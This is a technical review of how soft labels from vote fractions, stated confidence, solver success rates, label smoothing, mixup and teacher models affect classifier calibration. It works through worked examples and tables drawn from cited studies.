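Most of these experiments use tasks with three or more possible answers and measure calibration against people's opinions. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Image-Based Diagnostic Classifiers Using Probabilistic Labels*, Vega, Gorji and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a single sigmoid output to recognise hip dysplasia, fatty liver and glaucoma, and scored them against doctors' diagnoses.

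The soft labels were estimates instead of votes. For the hip scans, a specialist measures an angle between two bones and how much of the joint's ball the socket covers. A simple statistical model turned these measurements into a probability of dysplasia, which became the label for a network whose only input is the scan. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic in the table compares the expected and observed numbers of positive cases in groups with similar predictions, and lower values are better.

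| Condition | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Hosmer–Lemeshow, hard labels | Hosmer–Lemeshow, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip dysplasia | 74% | 80% | over 100 | 12.9 |
| Fatty liver | 90% | 81% | over 100 | 8.5 |
| Glaucoma | 55% | 69% | over 100 | 12.8 |

Calibration improved in all three tasks, even for fatty liver, where accuracy fell by nine percentage points. Vega and colleagues attribute the fall to misleading soft labels, because it isn't clear which features of a scan indicate a fatty liver. To fix this, they trained on the soft labels first and then on the hard labels, with a penalty for moving far from the weights learned from the soft labels. This gave accuracies of 83%, 89% and 77%, with Hosmer–Lemeshow statistics between 9 and 16.

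Vega and colleagues also report ECE, but those values are hard to believe. For fatty liver, the hard-label network has an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 0.53. ECE can't exceed the average distance between prediction and label, which is at most 0.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. With 90% accuracy, the maximum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. To reach 0.53, the network would have to predict almost exactly 0.5 for nearly every scan it classifies correctly, but Vega and colleagues describe networks whose predictions cluster near 0 and 1. They may have used a different formula for ECE.

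The test sets were also small, with 256 hip scans, 152 liver scans and about 48 retinal photographs. With 48 photographs, an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

In *Don’t waste a single annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels for text from annotators' disagreement, stated confidence and second choices. Classifiers trained on these labels were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained on hard labels, even when evaluated against hard labels. On ChaosNLI, by contrast, training on vote fractions worsened ECE measured against the majority label. Wu and colleagues studied tasks that are supposed to have one right answer, so an annotator's doubt may indicate that the hard label is likely to be wrong, rather than reflect a lasting difference of opinion.

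de Vries and Thierens (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, worked with tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one row per case. On artificial data with accurate soft labels, methods that used them consistently beat methods that used hard labels. On a real dataset with confidence scores, the two did equally well at predicting the hard labels, but the soft-label methods gave more accurate estimates of confidence.

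### Would more data remove the advantage?

The training sets in these experiments are small: at most 9,000 photographs with votes, about 2,000 sentence pairs or digits, and about 110 retinal photographs. Soft labels have an advantage on small datasets, but it should shrink as the data grow. If each hard label is one random outcome, a model needs many similar cases to learn that a class has a probability of 0.7, whereas an accurate soft label gives it that number directly.

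Vega and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two overlapping clusters of points. Correct soft labels gave much better accuracy than hard labels with only a few training points, but most of the difference was gone by 60 points. In de Vries and Thierens's simulation, soft labels also helped most with small samples and with data in which one answer was rare.

More data can't remove the bias in majority-vote labels, however, because extra examples only help a model learn the probability of a majority more precisely. Peterson and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the eight networks they first trained on 50,000 hard labels, the one that best predicted the original labels of held-out photographs ranked fourth at predicting people's votes, with a cross-entropy of 0.60. Training it on hard labels for 9,000 more photographs reduced the cross-entropy to 0.51, while training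 it on the vote fractions for those photographs instead reduced it to 0.26.

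## What happens when votes and estimates misstate the true probability?

More data can make up for random errors in the labels (noise), but not for errors in a consistent direction (bias). Suppose 70% of all readers would call each of many similar comments rude, and three randomly chosen readers vote on each comment. Three votes can only give a label of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but the labels average 0.7, and since cross-entropy is linear in the label, 0.7 is still the best prediction. If the developer instead recruits readers from a more sensitive group, 80% of whom find these comments rude, the labels average 0.8 and the model learns to predict 0.8.

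The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance between the average label and 0.7.

| Similar comments, three votes each | Random readers | Sensitive readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

For a single comment, the noise hides the bias. With 10,000 comments, only the bias is left.

### When the votes are about a fact

A vote fraction can estimate opinion without bias and still misstate the probability that a label is true. Suppose ten readers judge whether a chatbot wrote a comment. Each is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and chatbots wrote half of the comments. If seven readers vote yes and three vote no, the odds that a chatbot wrote the comment are (0.8/0.2)⁴, or 256 to 1, by the same calculation as for the two bird species. The probability is therefore 0.996, while the vote fraction is 0.7.

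In general, if each reader is right with probability a, the odds are

prior odds × (a/(1 − a))^(yes votes − no votes)

where the prior odds are the odds before anyone votes.

| Yes votes out of ten | Vote fraction | Probability if chatbots write half of all comments | Probability if they write 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.941 | 0.640 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
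| 8 | 0.8 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |

A model trained on the vote fractions learns to predict the average vote fraction instead of these probabilities. If P is the probability, given the text, that a chatbot wrote the comment, that average is 0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6P. The model predicts 0.8 for comments that a chatbot certainly wrote and 0.2 for those that a person certainly wrote, which are the correct probabilities that the next reader will answer "chatbot".

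### Vote fractions against reference answers

Singer and colleagues measured this error on 39 datasets with a reference answer for every item, including image, sentiment and toxicity tasks. They compared vote fractions with three methods for estimating the probability of the true answer: Dawid–Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on simulated annotators. The vote fractions were underconfident, and the other three methods were overconfident by about as much. The table gives the average ECE and the results of two corrections.

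| Method | Uncorrected | Rescaled | Mixed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote fraction | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.085 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.136 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| GLAD | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| CrowdFM | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

Their main theorem shows why adding votes doesn't by itself make the vote fraction calibrated. It assumes that annotators err independently given the true answer, and that every annotator's share of the total weight approaches zero as the crowd grows. Under these conditions, the calibration error of the vote fraction approaches zero if and only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if 1,000 annotators are each right 80% of the time, the fraction is close to 0.8 when the answer is yes and close to 0.2 when it is no. The answer is therefore almost certainly yes when the fraction is 0.8, so the fraction understates the probability by about 0.2.

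With very few votes, the label can instead be overconfident. A single reader's vote is right only 80% of the time, but it sets the label to 0 or 1.

Singer and colleagues also prove that the exact probability of the true answer given the votes is calibrated for any number of annotators. Dawid–Skene is a method for estimating this probability, so its overconfidence needs another explanation.

Shared mistakes are a likely cause. Suppose 5% of the comments are deceptive and each reader gets them wrong 80% of the time, while readers get the other comments right 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 77%. A method that treats all mistakes as independent would turn ten yes votes out of ten into a probability of 0.99999. The correct probability is 0.95, because a unanimous vote could come from a deceptive comment. If more readers voted and all said yes, the method's estimate would move even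 closer to 1, but the correct probability would stay at about 0.95.

Singer and colleagues assume in their proofs that annotators are independent and leave dependence to future work, so their results don't establish dependence as a cause. Small datasets may also contribute, since they make it hard to estimate each annotator's reliability. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten votes per item, Dawid–Skene's ECE was only 0.054, while the vote fraction's was still 0.123.

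### Correcting the labels with known answers

Both corrections in the table use a separate set of items with known answers. Rescaling (temperature scaling) divides the logit of each estimated probability by one constant, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on those items. It more than halved the ECE of the three model-based methods but did little for the vote fraction. One reason may be that unanimous votes give labels of exactly 0 or 1, which rescaling cannot change.

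Before rescaling, the mixing method averages the vote fraction, the Dawid–Skene estimate and the estimate being corrected, so that underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel. This helped the vote fraction most, whose ECE fell from 0.123 to 0.019 on the six large datasets with many votes. For the model-based methods, rescaling alone was slightly better on average.

Correcting vote fractions can also make their calibration worse. Singer and colleagues had eleven language models label 800 sentence pairs that people had already labelled. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the vote fractions was 0.169 for the people and about 0.02 for the language models, but rescaling the language models' fractions raised their ECE to 0.119. A developer should therefore test a correction on held-out examples with known answers.

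The items with known answers also need the same base rate as the training data. In the chatbot table, six yes votes imply a probability of 0.94 at one base rate and 0.64 at another.

A model trained on perfectly calibrated labels can still be miscalibrated. If the developer in the chatbot example replaces the vote fractions with the exact probabilities for a 50% base rate, comments whose text makes it certain that a chatbot wrote them get an average label of 0.975. That is much better than 0.8 but still below 1, because some of these comments get close votes, which lower their labels. More votes would close this gap.

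### Probabilities that people state

An annotator who says "I am 70% sure" may be biased too. Pavlovic and colleagues, summarising research in cognitive science, report that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. People show little overall overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but a lot when asked for a range that should contain an unknown number. Yes/no labels are therefore a relatively favourable case, though an average over many questions can hide errors on particular kinds of question.

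In Pavlovic and colleagues' digit experiments, annotators could answer "unsure" without having to estimate a probability, but a developer still has to convert that answer to a number. Counting "unsure" as a full yes instead of half a yes changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Averaging stated probabilities doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and it can add underconfidence even if each person is well calibrated. Suppose half of all lesions of some type are malignant, and two doctors each correctly conclude from separate evidence that a lesion has a 0.7 chance of being malignant. Their combined evidence gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or a probability of 0.84, but the average of their answers is 0.7. If both doctors had relied on the same photograph instead, 0.7 would be right.

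### Success rates for steps of reasoning

Some soft labels come from repeated attempts by a language model. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem, so that a developer can select the best of several solutions or train a model to produce better ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised a way to train process reward models without human labels. A language model, called the solver, finishes the solution several times from a given step. If three of eight attempts reach the known correct answer, the soft label for the step is 3/8.

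Many developers use a hard label instead, which is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the label after N attempts is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Solver's chance of success | Average soft label | Average hard label, 8 attempts | Average hard label, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
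| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

The soft label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the solver's success rate, while the hard label greatly overestimates that rate on difficult problems. *Athena* (2025) likewise notes that hard labels depend on the number of attempts, the problem's difficulty and the solver's ability.

But many developers want to know whether the step itself is correct, and success rates can mislead them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A wrong step gets a high label if the solver notices the mistake and corrects it, and a correct step gets a low label if the solver makes a mistake afterwards. With eight attempts per step, hard labels from seven different solvers agreed with human judgements only 61% to 67% of the time. The largest solver did no better than the smallest, perhaps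 because stronger models are better at recovering from a wrong step.

#### Which labels train better scorers?

Soft labels did better in two comparisons. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used eight attempts per estimate and left out questions that were too easy or too hard for the solver. The scorer classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones.

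*MM-PRM* (2025) tested scorers by having them pick one of 16 solutions to each of 500 problems with pictures. When solutions were ranked by average step score, the scorer trained on soft labels picked a correct answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the one trained on hard labels. The solver was right 33.9% of the time without any scorer, so the hard-label scorer hardly helped. Soft labels also did better under the five other ways of combining step scores, although the smallest difference, 0.6 percentage points, could easily be chance.

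In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba found that hard labels clearly beat soft ones, but only after they filtered the data. On unfiltered data, again with eight attempts per step, both kinds of label scored 40.2 out of 100 in a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The researchers then asked a large language model to check the steps, and kept only solutions where its verdict and the hard labels agreed on the location of the first error. This cut three million examples to 1.5 million.

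Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that eight attempts give a noisy estimate, but noise alone doesn't change the best prediction, so it is unlikely to matter much with over a million examples. The second is more convincing. A step is either correct or not, so a correct step should be labelled 1 even if its success rate is lower. *GenPRM* (2025) points out that many steps with a success rate above zero are wrong. A wrong step with one lucky success in eight gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125, so on unfiltered data the soft label is closer to the correct value of 0. Filtering removes many of these cases. The remaining hard labels are mostly right, but the soft labels are still too low for correct steps with a success rate below 1.

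The Alibaba team also describes using a different loss for each kind of label, squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard labels, so some of the advantage of hard labels in its comparison may come from the loss. *MM-PRM*, by contrast, used cross-entropy for its soft labels.

More data did not make up for the bias. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples with labels from repeated attempts scored 40.1 on the test of finding the first error, while one trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples scored 56.5.

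#### Fractions or counts?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, are more concerned about noise. They argue that cross-entropy makes a model fit the observed fraction of successes as if it were the true success rate, so they train their scorer to predict the number of successes instead. The scorer outputs a beta distribution, whose precision indicates how certain the estimate is. The loss is minus the log-probability that this distribution implies for the observed count.

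As with votes, training on the fraction of successes gives the same best prediction as training on each success and failure separately, as long as every step has the same number of attempts (16 in their data). The beta distribution adds an estimate of how much the true success rate may differ from the mean.

This estimate seems useful. When the scorer chose among 16 solutions, final accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a cross-entropy scorer, depending on the underlying model. But the selection rule also penalised steps with uncertain scores, so the gain doesn't show that the predicted success rates were better.

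#### Whose success rate?

A success rate is specific to the solver that produced it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits a scorer's error for a new solver into two parts: the error in predicting the original solver's success rate, and the difference between the two solvers' success rates. More training data can reduce only the first part. If the original solver succeeds 70% of the time from a given step and the new one succeeds 30% of the time, a scorer that predicts the original solver's rate perfectly will overestimate the new solver's rate by 40 percentage points.

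In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested Zhang and colleagues' released scorer with six solvers. On a standard set of competition problems, its ECE against measured success rates ranged from 0.10 for one of the stronger solvers to 0.28 for the weakest. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Most of the errors were overestimates, probably in part because the scorer learned from filtered hard labels, which describe whether a step is correct rather than how often a solver succeeds from there.

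Overestimates matter when a developer uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success, a 99% chance of at least one success takes 44 attempts. If the scorer predicts 0.57, the average hard label in that case, six attempts seem to be enough, but they have only a 47% chance of producing a success. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected scores led to about one attempt per problem, and the weakest solver got 23% of the standard problems right. It got 48% right with a fixed 64 attempts per problem, and 46% with about a third fewer attempts than that after the scorer was recalibrated.

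### Shrinking fractions from few votes

Imaginary votes, which improved the ten-vote fractions on ChaosNLI, reduce noise but add a bias. With s imaginary votes whose average is c, a label based on k yes votes out of m becomes

(k + sc) / (m + s)

Adding s artificial votes, a fraction c of them yes, to m real votes biases the label by s(c − p)/(m + s) on average, where p is the yes-rate. For example, if a developer adds half a yes and half a no (s = 1, c = 0.5) to three votes on comments with a yes-rate of 0.9, the average label falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

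| Comments with a yes-rate of 0.9, three votes each | Typical error without imaginary votes | Typical error with half a yes and half a no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 100, averaged | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Shrinking makes a single comment's label slightly more accurate but makes the average over many comments much less accurate. It should therefore help a network that tends to memorise individual labels and harm a model that averages over many similar examples. Setting c to the dataset's average label instead of 0.5 at least keeps that average unchanged if every comment has the same number of votes.

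If every comment has the same number of votes, the developer can also remove the bias after training. For three real votes plus half a yes and half a no, the corrected value of a prediction q is (4q − 0.5)/3, which brings 0.8 back to 0.9. No single formula works if the number of votes varies between comments.

### Recalibrating the trained model

A developer who can't repair the labels can correct the model's predictions, using new cases with known outcomes. The right correction depends on the bias. A model trained on the overcautious dermatologists' labels might predict 0.7 when the true probability is 0.4. Dividing the logit by a positive constant can't fix this, because it never moves a prediction across 0.5, but subtracting 1.25 from the logit would. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors because it fits any curve that never falls, but it needs more data.

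All of these methods give the same correction to every case with the same prediction. Park and colleagues found that such corrections often failed on the AIME problems, because the scorer's errors depended on the problem and the solver. They instead retrained the scorer's last layer for each solver, using measured success rates on 500 training problems, so that the correction could depend on the content of the solution. The average ECE across the six solvers fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on the standard problems and from 0.38 to 0.07 on the AIME problems.

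The low ECE on AIME overstates how well calibrated the scorers are. The solvers got between 0.4% and 14% of these problems right on a single attempt, so a scorer can reach a low ECE just by predicting values near zero. When every bin gets equal weight, the error after recalibration was still between 0.13 and 0.40.

Xie and colleagues corrected their labels in two steps. They first asked a language model to identify attempts in which the solver had corrected the step in question, and counted those attempts as failures. This raised their scorer's average result on the test of finding the first error from 30.4 to 44.3. They then repeatedly replaced labels that differed strongly from the scorer's predictions with those predictions, which raised the result to 57.4. The order matters because a scorer trained on biased labels reproduces the bias, so relabelling with its predictions would keep it.

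## Do label smoothing, mixup and teacher models have the same effect?

All three methods usually make predictions less extreme, but they soften labels in different ways. Label smoothing moves every hard label by the same amount. Mixup sets each label according to the proportions in which it blends two examples. A teacher model estimates a label for each case. None of them requires paying for more human votes to measure how uncertain a case is.

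### What label smoothing teaches a model

With strength e, label smoothing replaces the hard label y in a yes/no task with (1 − e)y + e/2, which is 0.95 or 0.05 at e = 0.1. If the true probability is p, the average label, and therefore the best prediction, is

q = (1 − e)p + e/2

| True probability | Logit | Best prediction, e = 0.1 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
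| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.94 | 2.77 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.95 | 2.94 |

A model that learns these predictions perfectly is underconfident. Each prediction is too close to 0.5 by e times the distance between p and 0.5. This error is 0.02 for the rude comment and 0.05 for a case where p is 0 or 1.

Smoothing can still improve the calibration of a network that would otherwise be overconfident. For example, a network that memorises its hard labels and gets 8% of new cases wrong is overconfident by about 0.08. If smoothing at e = 0.1 lowers its confidence to 0.95, the gap shrinks to 0.03, and e = 0.16 would close it. The right strength for such a network is twice its error rate, which the developer doesn't know before training. If a network gets only 1% of new cases wrong, e = 0.1 replaces an overconfidence of 0.01 with an underconfidence of 0.04.

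Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − e/2) / (1 − e)

The correction turns 0.68 back into 0.7. It would turn predictions above 0.95 into probabilities above 1, so the developer has to cap the results at 1. As with focal loss, correcting an overfitted network brings back the overconfidence that the softer target had offset.

Smoothing towards 0.5 inflates the predicted probabilities of rare events. If 1% of cases are positive, the average label at e = 0.1 is 0.059, almost six times the true rate. Smoothing towards the base rate b instead, with labels (1 − e)y + eb, keeps the average at 1%, although it still pulls individual predictions towards b.

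Lienen and Hüllermeier argue in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* that a target of 0.95 is as arbitrary as a target of 1. Their alternative accepts a range of predictions. With a setting of 0.1, any prediction that gives the observed answer at least 0.9 has zero loss, and lower predictions are penalised by their KL divergence from 0.9. In their image experiments, this improved calibration, often even over methods that need extra data.

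For yes/no questions, the added freedom is smaller than it seems. Suppose 99% of a group of indistinguishable comments are labeled 1. Once the prediction is above 0.9, the comments labeled 1 no longer affect it, but the few labeled 0 still pull it down, and the expected loss is lowest at 0.892. Ordinary smoothing with e = 0.2 has the same optimum. The two methods have different optima only when all the comments in a group have the same label, though a network that is rarely trained on two similar inputs has more freedom than this calculation suggests.

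### Platt's targets

John Platt derived a form of smoothing that fades as the data grow. Platt scaling turns a classifier's score into a probability by fitting a logistic regression with the score as its only feature. If the score happens to separate all the positives from the negatives, the weight can grow without limit. To prevent this, Platt replaced the hard labels with

- (N + 1)/(N + 2) for each of the N positives
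- 1/(M + 2) for each of the M negatives

The formulas come from Bayes' rule, with the assumption that before any data are seen, the probability that the label is 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After N cases with the label 1 and none with the label 0, the expected probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of 1s after adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 to the N real labels.

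Platt's formula gives positive examples a target of 0.9 when there are 8 of them, 0.99 when there are 98 and 0.999 when there are 998. Label smoothing at e = 0.1 gives them a target of 0.95, which matches Platt's formula for 18 positives, and the target stays at 0.95 even when there are a million.

Platt's targets also work much better for rare events. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, they average 0.0102, close to the true share of positives, 0.01.

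### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a finished model's logits by one constant fitted on held-out examples, the temperature T:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. At T = 2, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because halving the logit changes the odds from 9 to their square root, 3. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the constant term. In a yes/no task, it never changes the order of two predictions.

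No single temperature exactly undoes label smoothing. In the table of best predictions, recovering a true probability of 0.7 requires multiplying the logit by 1.12, while recovering 0.99 requires multiplying it by 1.66. A smoothed model may therefore remain miscalibrated after temperature scaling.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) collected results for ResNet-50 image networks on three sets of photographs. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

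| Photographs | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.038, then 0.010 | 0.033, then 0.016 | 0.029, then 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.136, then 0.029 | 0.067, then 0.042 | 0.087, then 0.021 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.032, then 0.032 | 0.032, then 0.025 | 0.019, then 0.019 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing halved the network's ECE before temperature scaling, but after temperature scaling the network trained on hard labels had the lower ECE. The same happened on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet. A developer with held-out examples should compare the methods after temperature scaling.

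### Smoothing and the ranking of mistakes

In selective classification, a system answers only when the model is confident and passes the remaining cases to a person. This depends on the model giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. The smoothed target preserves the order of the predictions, since a higher p always gives a higher q. But in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing consistently made the ranking worse, even when it improved accuracy.

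In one test, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, then ran it on a mix of 40,000 other photographs and about 51,000 sketches. The table gives the error rates among the 10% of images with the most confident predictions.

| Smoothing strength | Photographs | Sketches | All accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
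| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Xia and colleagues explain this with the gradient. For a yes/no task, the average gradient with respect to the logit is q − p with hard labels and q − (1 − e)p − e/2 with smoothed ones. The difference between them is

e(p − 1/2)

Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for two comments whose true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.4. At e = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.045 to the first comment's gradient, which pushes the logit down and reduces confidence in a prediction that is probably right. It subtracts 0.01 from the second comment's gradient, which pushes the logit up and slightly increases confidence in a prediction that is probably wrong.

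If the model could fit both comments, it would still reach the best prediction for each and rank them correctly. The argument therefore applies only where the model fits some cases poorly, and it concerns a push during training rather than the final result. Measurements on test images support the argument. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed networks had higher top logits when they were wrong than when they were right. Networks trained on hard labels showed little difference.

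The evidence for yes/no tasks is weaker. Xia and colleagues tested small networks on bank marketing data, online shopping data and film reviews. They used a smoothing strength of 0.6, which turns labels of 1 and 0 into 0.7 and 0.3, though developers rarely smooth that heavily. Smoothing worsened the ranking on all three datasets, but less clearly on the bank and shopping data, where the models made few errors and the estimates were imprecise.

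For tasks with many classes, Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, which divides the top logit by a measure of the size of all the logits. It recovered most of the lost ranking quality, but it can't help a yes/no classifier with a single logit z. After centring, the two classes have logits z/2 and −z/2, so the ratio is the same for every input. Temperature scaling and the inverse smoothing formula can't repair such a classifier's ranking either, because they don't change the order of its predictions.

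### Smoothing in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of K tokens. Label smoothing with strength e divides e equally among them, so each gets e/K. If K is 100,000 and e is 0.1, the correct token gets a label just above 0.9 and every other token gets one in a million.

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning made openly available models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Instruction tuning uses written examples to train a model to follow requests. Smoothing the labels during this tuning reduced the calibration error and barely affected accuracy.

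The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but much smaller for those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as strongly, so there is less overconfidence for smoothing to offset. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether smoothing makes longer answers more reliable.

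### How mixup labels its blends

Mixup draws a ratio λ at random and combines two training examples:

- new input = λ × first input + (1 − λ) × second input
- new label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

A setting α controls how likely each blending ratio is. At α = 1, all ratios from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Lower values make most blends resemble one of the originals, and higher values make more of them nearly even. Words are harder to average than pixels, so for text Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, blended the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network.

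The label mixup gives a blended input may not be the true probability for that input. Suppose the correct label is 1 when a feature x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Blending 70% of an example at x = 1 with 30% of an example at x = −3 gives x = −0.2, where the correct label is 0, but mixup assigns 0.7. Blending two examples with the same label can also produce a wrong label. If examples at x = −1 and x = 1 are harmless (label 0) and those at x = 0 are rude (label 1), an even blend of the two harmless examples falls at x = 0 but is labeled 0.

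*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that mixup produces some wrong labels unless the true probability changes linearly with the input. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of a network trained with mixup began to fall after about 200 epochs, while its training loss kept falling. A network trained on hard labels showed no such decline in accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the network trained with mixup first learns the pattern that most blended examples share and later fits the wrong labels too.

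The training loss can be misleading with mixup. In a yes/no task with equally many 1s and 0s and α = 1, the average loss can't go below 0.25, because half of the blends combine different labels and the resulting soft labels have an average entropy of 0.5.

### Is mixup good for calibration?

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup improved calibration on several image and text datasets, with the lowest ECE at an α between 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values made the networks underconfident, a problem that *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also reports. Blending the images but giving each blend the hard label of the nearer original did not bring the same benefit, which suggests that the soft labels contributed to the improvement.

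Other results conflict with this. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives evidence that mixup can worsen calibration, while *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* proves that it helps in certain statistical models with many features.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, traced much of the disagreement to the choice of α and to whether researchers had applied temperature scaling. They compared mixup with hard labels on four sets of photographs, using four network sizes and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons before temperature scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% afterwards. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can be the worse choice after temperature scaling.

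The differences that remain after temperature scaling are often small. For the largest network on Tiny-ImageNet, mixup with α = 0.5 reduced the ECE from 0.216 to 0.033 before temperature scaling. After scaling, the ECE was 0.013 with hard labels and 0.018 with mixup. Mixup would therefore greatly improve calibration here only if the developer couldn't set aside examples for temperature scaling.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a hidden form of label smoothing. Averaged over all the partners it could be mixed with, an example's label moves towards the dataset's mean label. In a balanced yes/no task with α = 1, a label of 1 becomes 0.875 on average, as it would under label smoothing with e = 0.25. When the researchers tested parts of mixup separately, the versions with softened labels had much higher ECE after temperature scaling than those with hard labels, but the hard-label versions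 were less accurate than full mixup.

#### When one temperature is not enough

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) makes a theoretical case for mixup. Suppose half of all comments are clear and readers split evenly over the others. A network that has memorised its labels might give every comment a logit of 10 or −10. Its predictions are right for all the clear comments and half of the disputed ones, or 75% overall, so the best temperature turns every prediction into 0.75 or 0.25. These predictions are calibrated on average, but too cautious for the clear comments and too confident for the disputed ones.

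Chidambaram and Ge prove that when many classes overlap, such a network can do no better than random guessing, as measured by KL divergence, even at the best temperature. A modified mixup avoids this under additional assumptions, because it also trains the network on points between the examples.

They also tested ordinary mixup on a yes/no task with 300 features. The two classes formed clouds of points that overlapped more as their centres moved closer together.

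| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Cross-entropy, hard labels with temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, mixup | ECE, hard labels with temperature scaling | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.87 | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.17 | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The cross-entropies of 3.73 and 4.30 suggest a fault in the temperature scaling. A very high temperature moves every prediction to about 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693, so a well-chosen temperature should never do much worse than that. The search for the temperature probably stopped too early. The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment, but the table can't show how mixup compares with correct temperature scaling.

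#### Better blends and better labels

Luo and colleagues tried to fix the labels. They used an image generator to produce realistic pictures partway between two classes, such as a cat and a dog. The generator's mixing ratio can be a poor label, because a picture made with a ratio of 0.5 may look almost entirely like a cat. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to relabel each picture according to where it lay between typical examples of the two classes.

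On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained with these pictures had an ECE of 0.052 with the mixing ratios as labels and 0.013 with the new labels. Accuracy hardly changed. Since the pictures were the same, the improvement came from the labels. Part of the improvement may come from a setting that controls how soft the new labels are overall, which the researchers tuned on validation data.

### Learning from a teacher

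A student learns whatever probability t its teacher gives, errors included, and more training data doesn't remove those errors.

A teacher can still be more useful than hard labels, because its labels vary less. Suppose each hard label is one random reader's answer, and the true yes-rate of a group of similar comments is 0.7. The table compares the typical error of the mean of the hard labels with the errors of two teachers, each with its own constant error across the group.

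| Similar comments | Hard labels | Teacher that predicts 0.75 | Teacher that predicts 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

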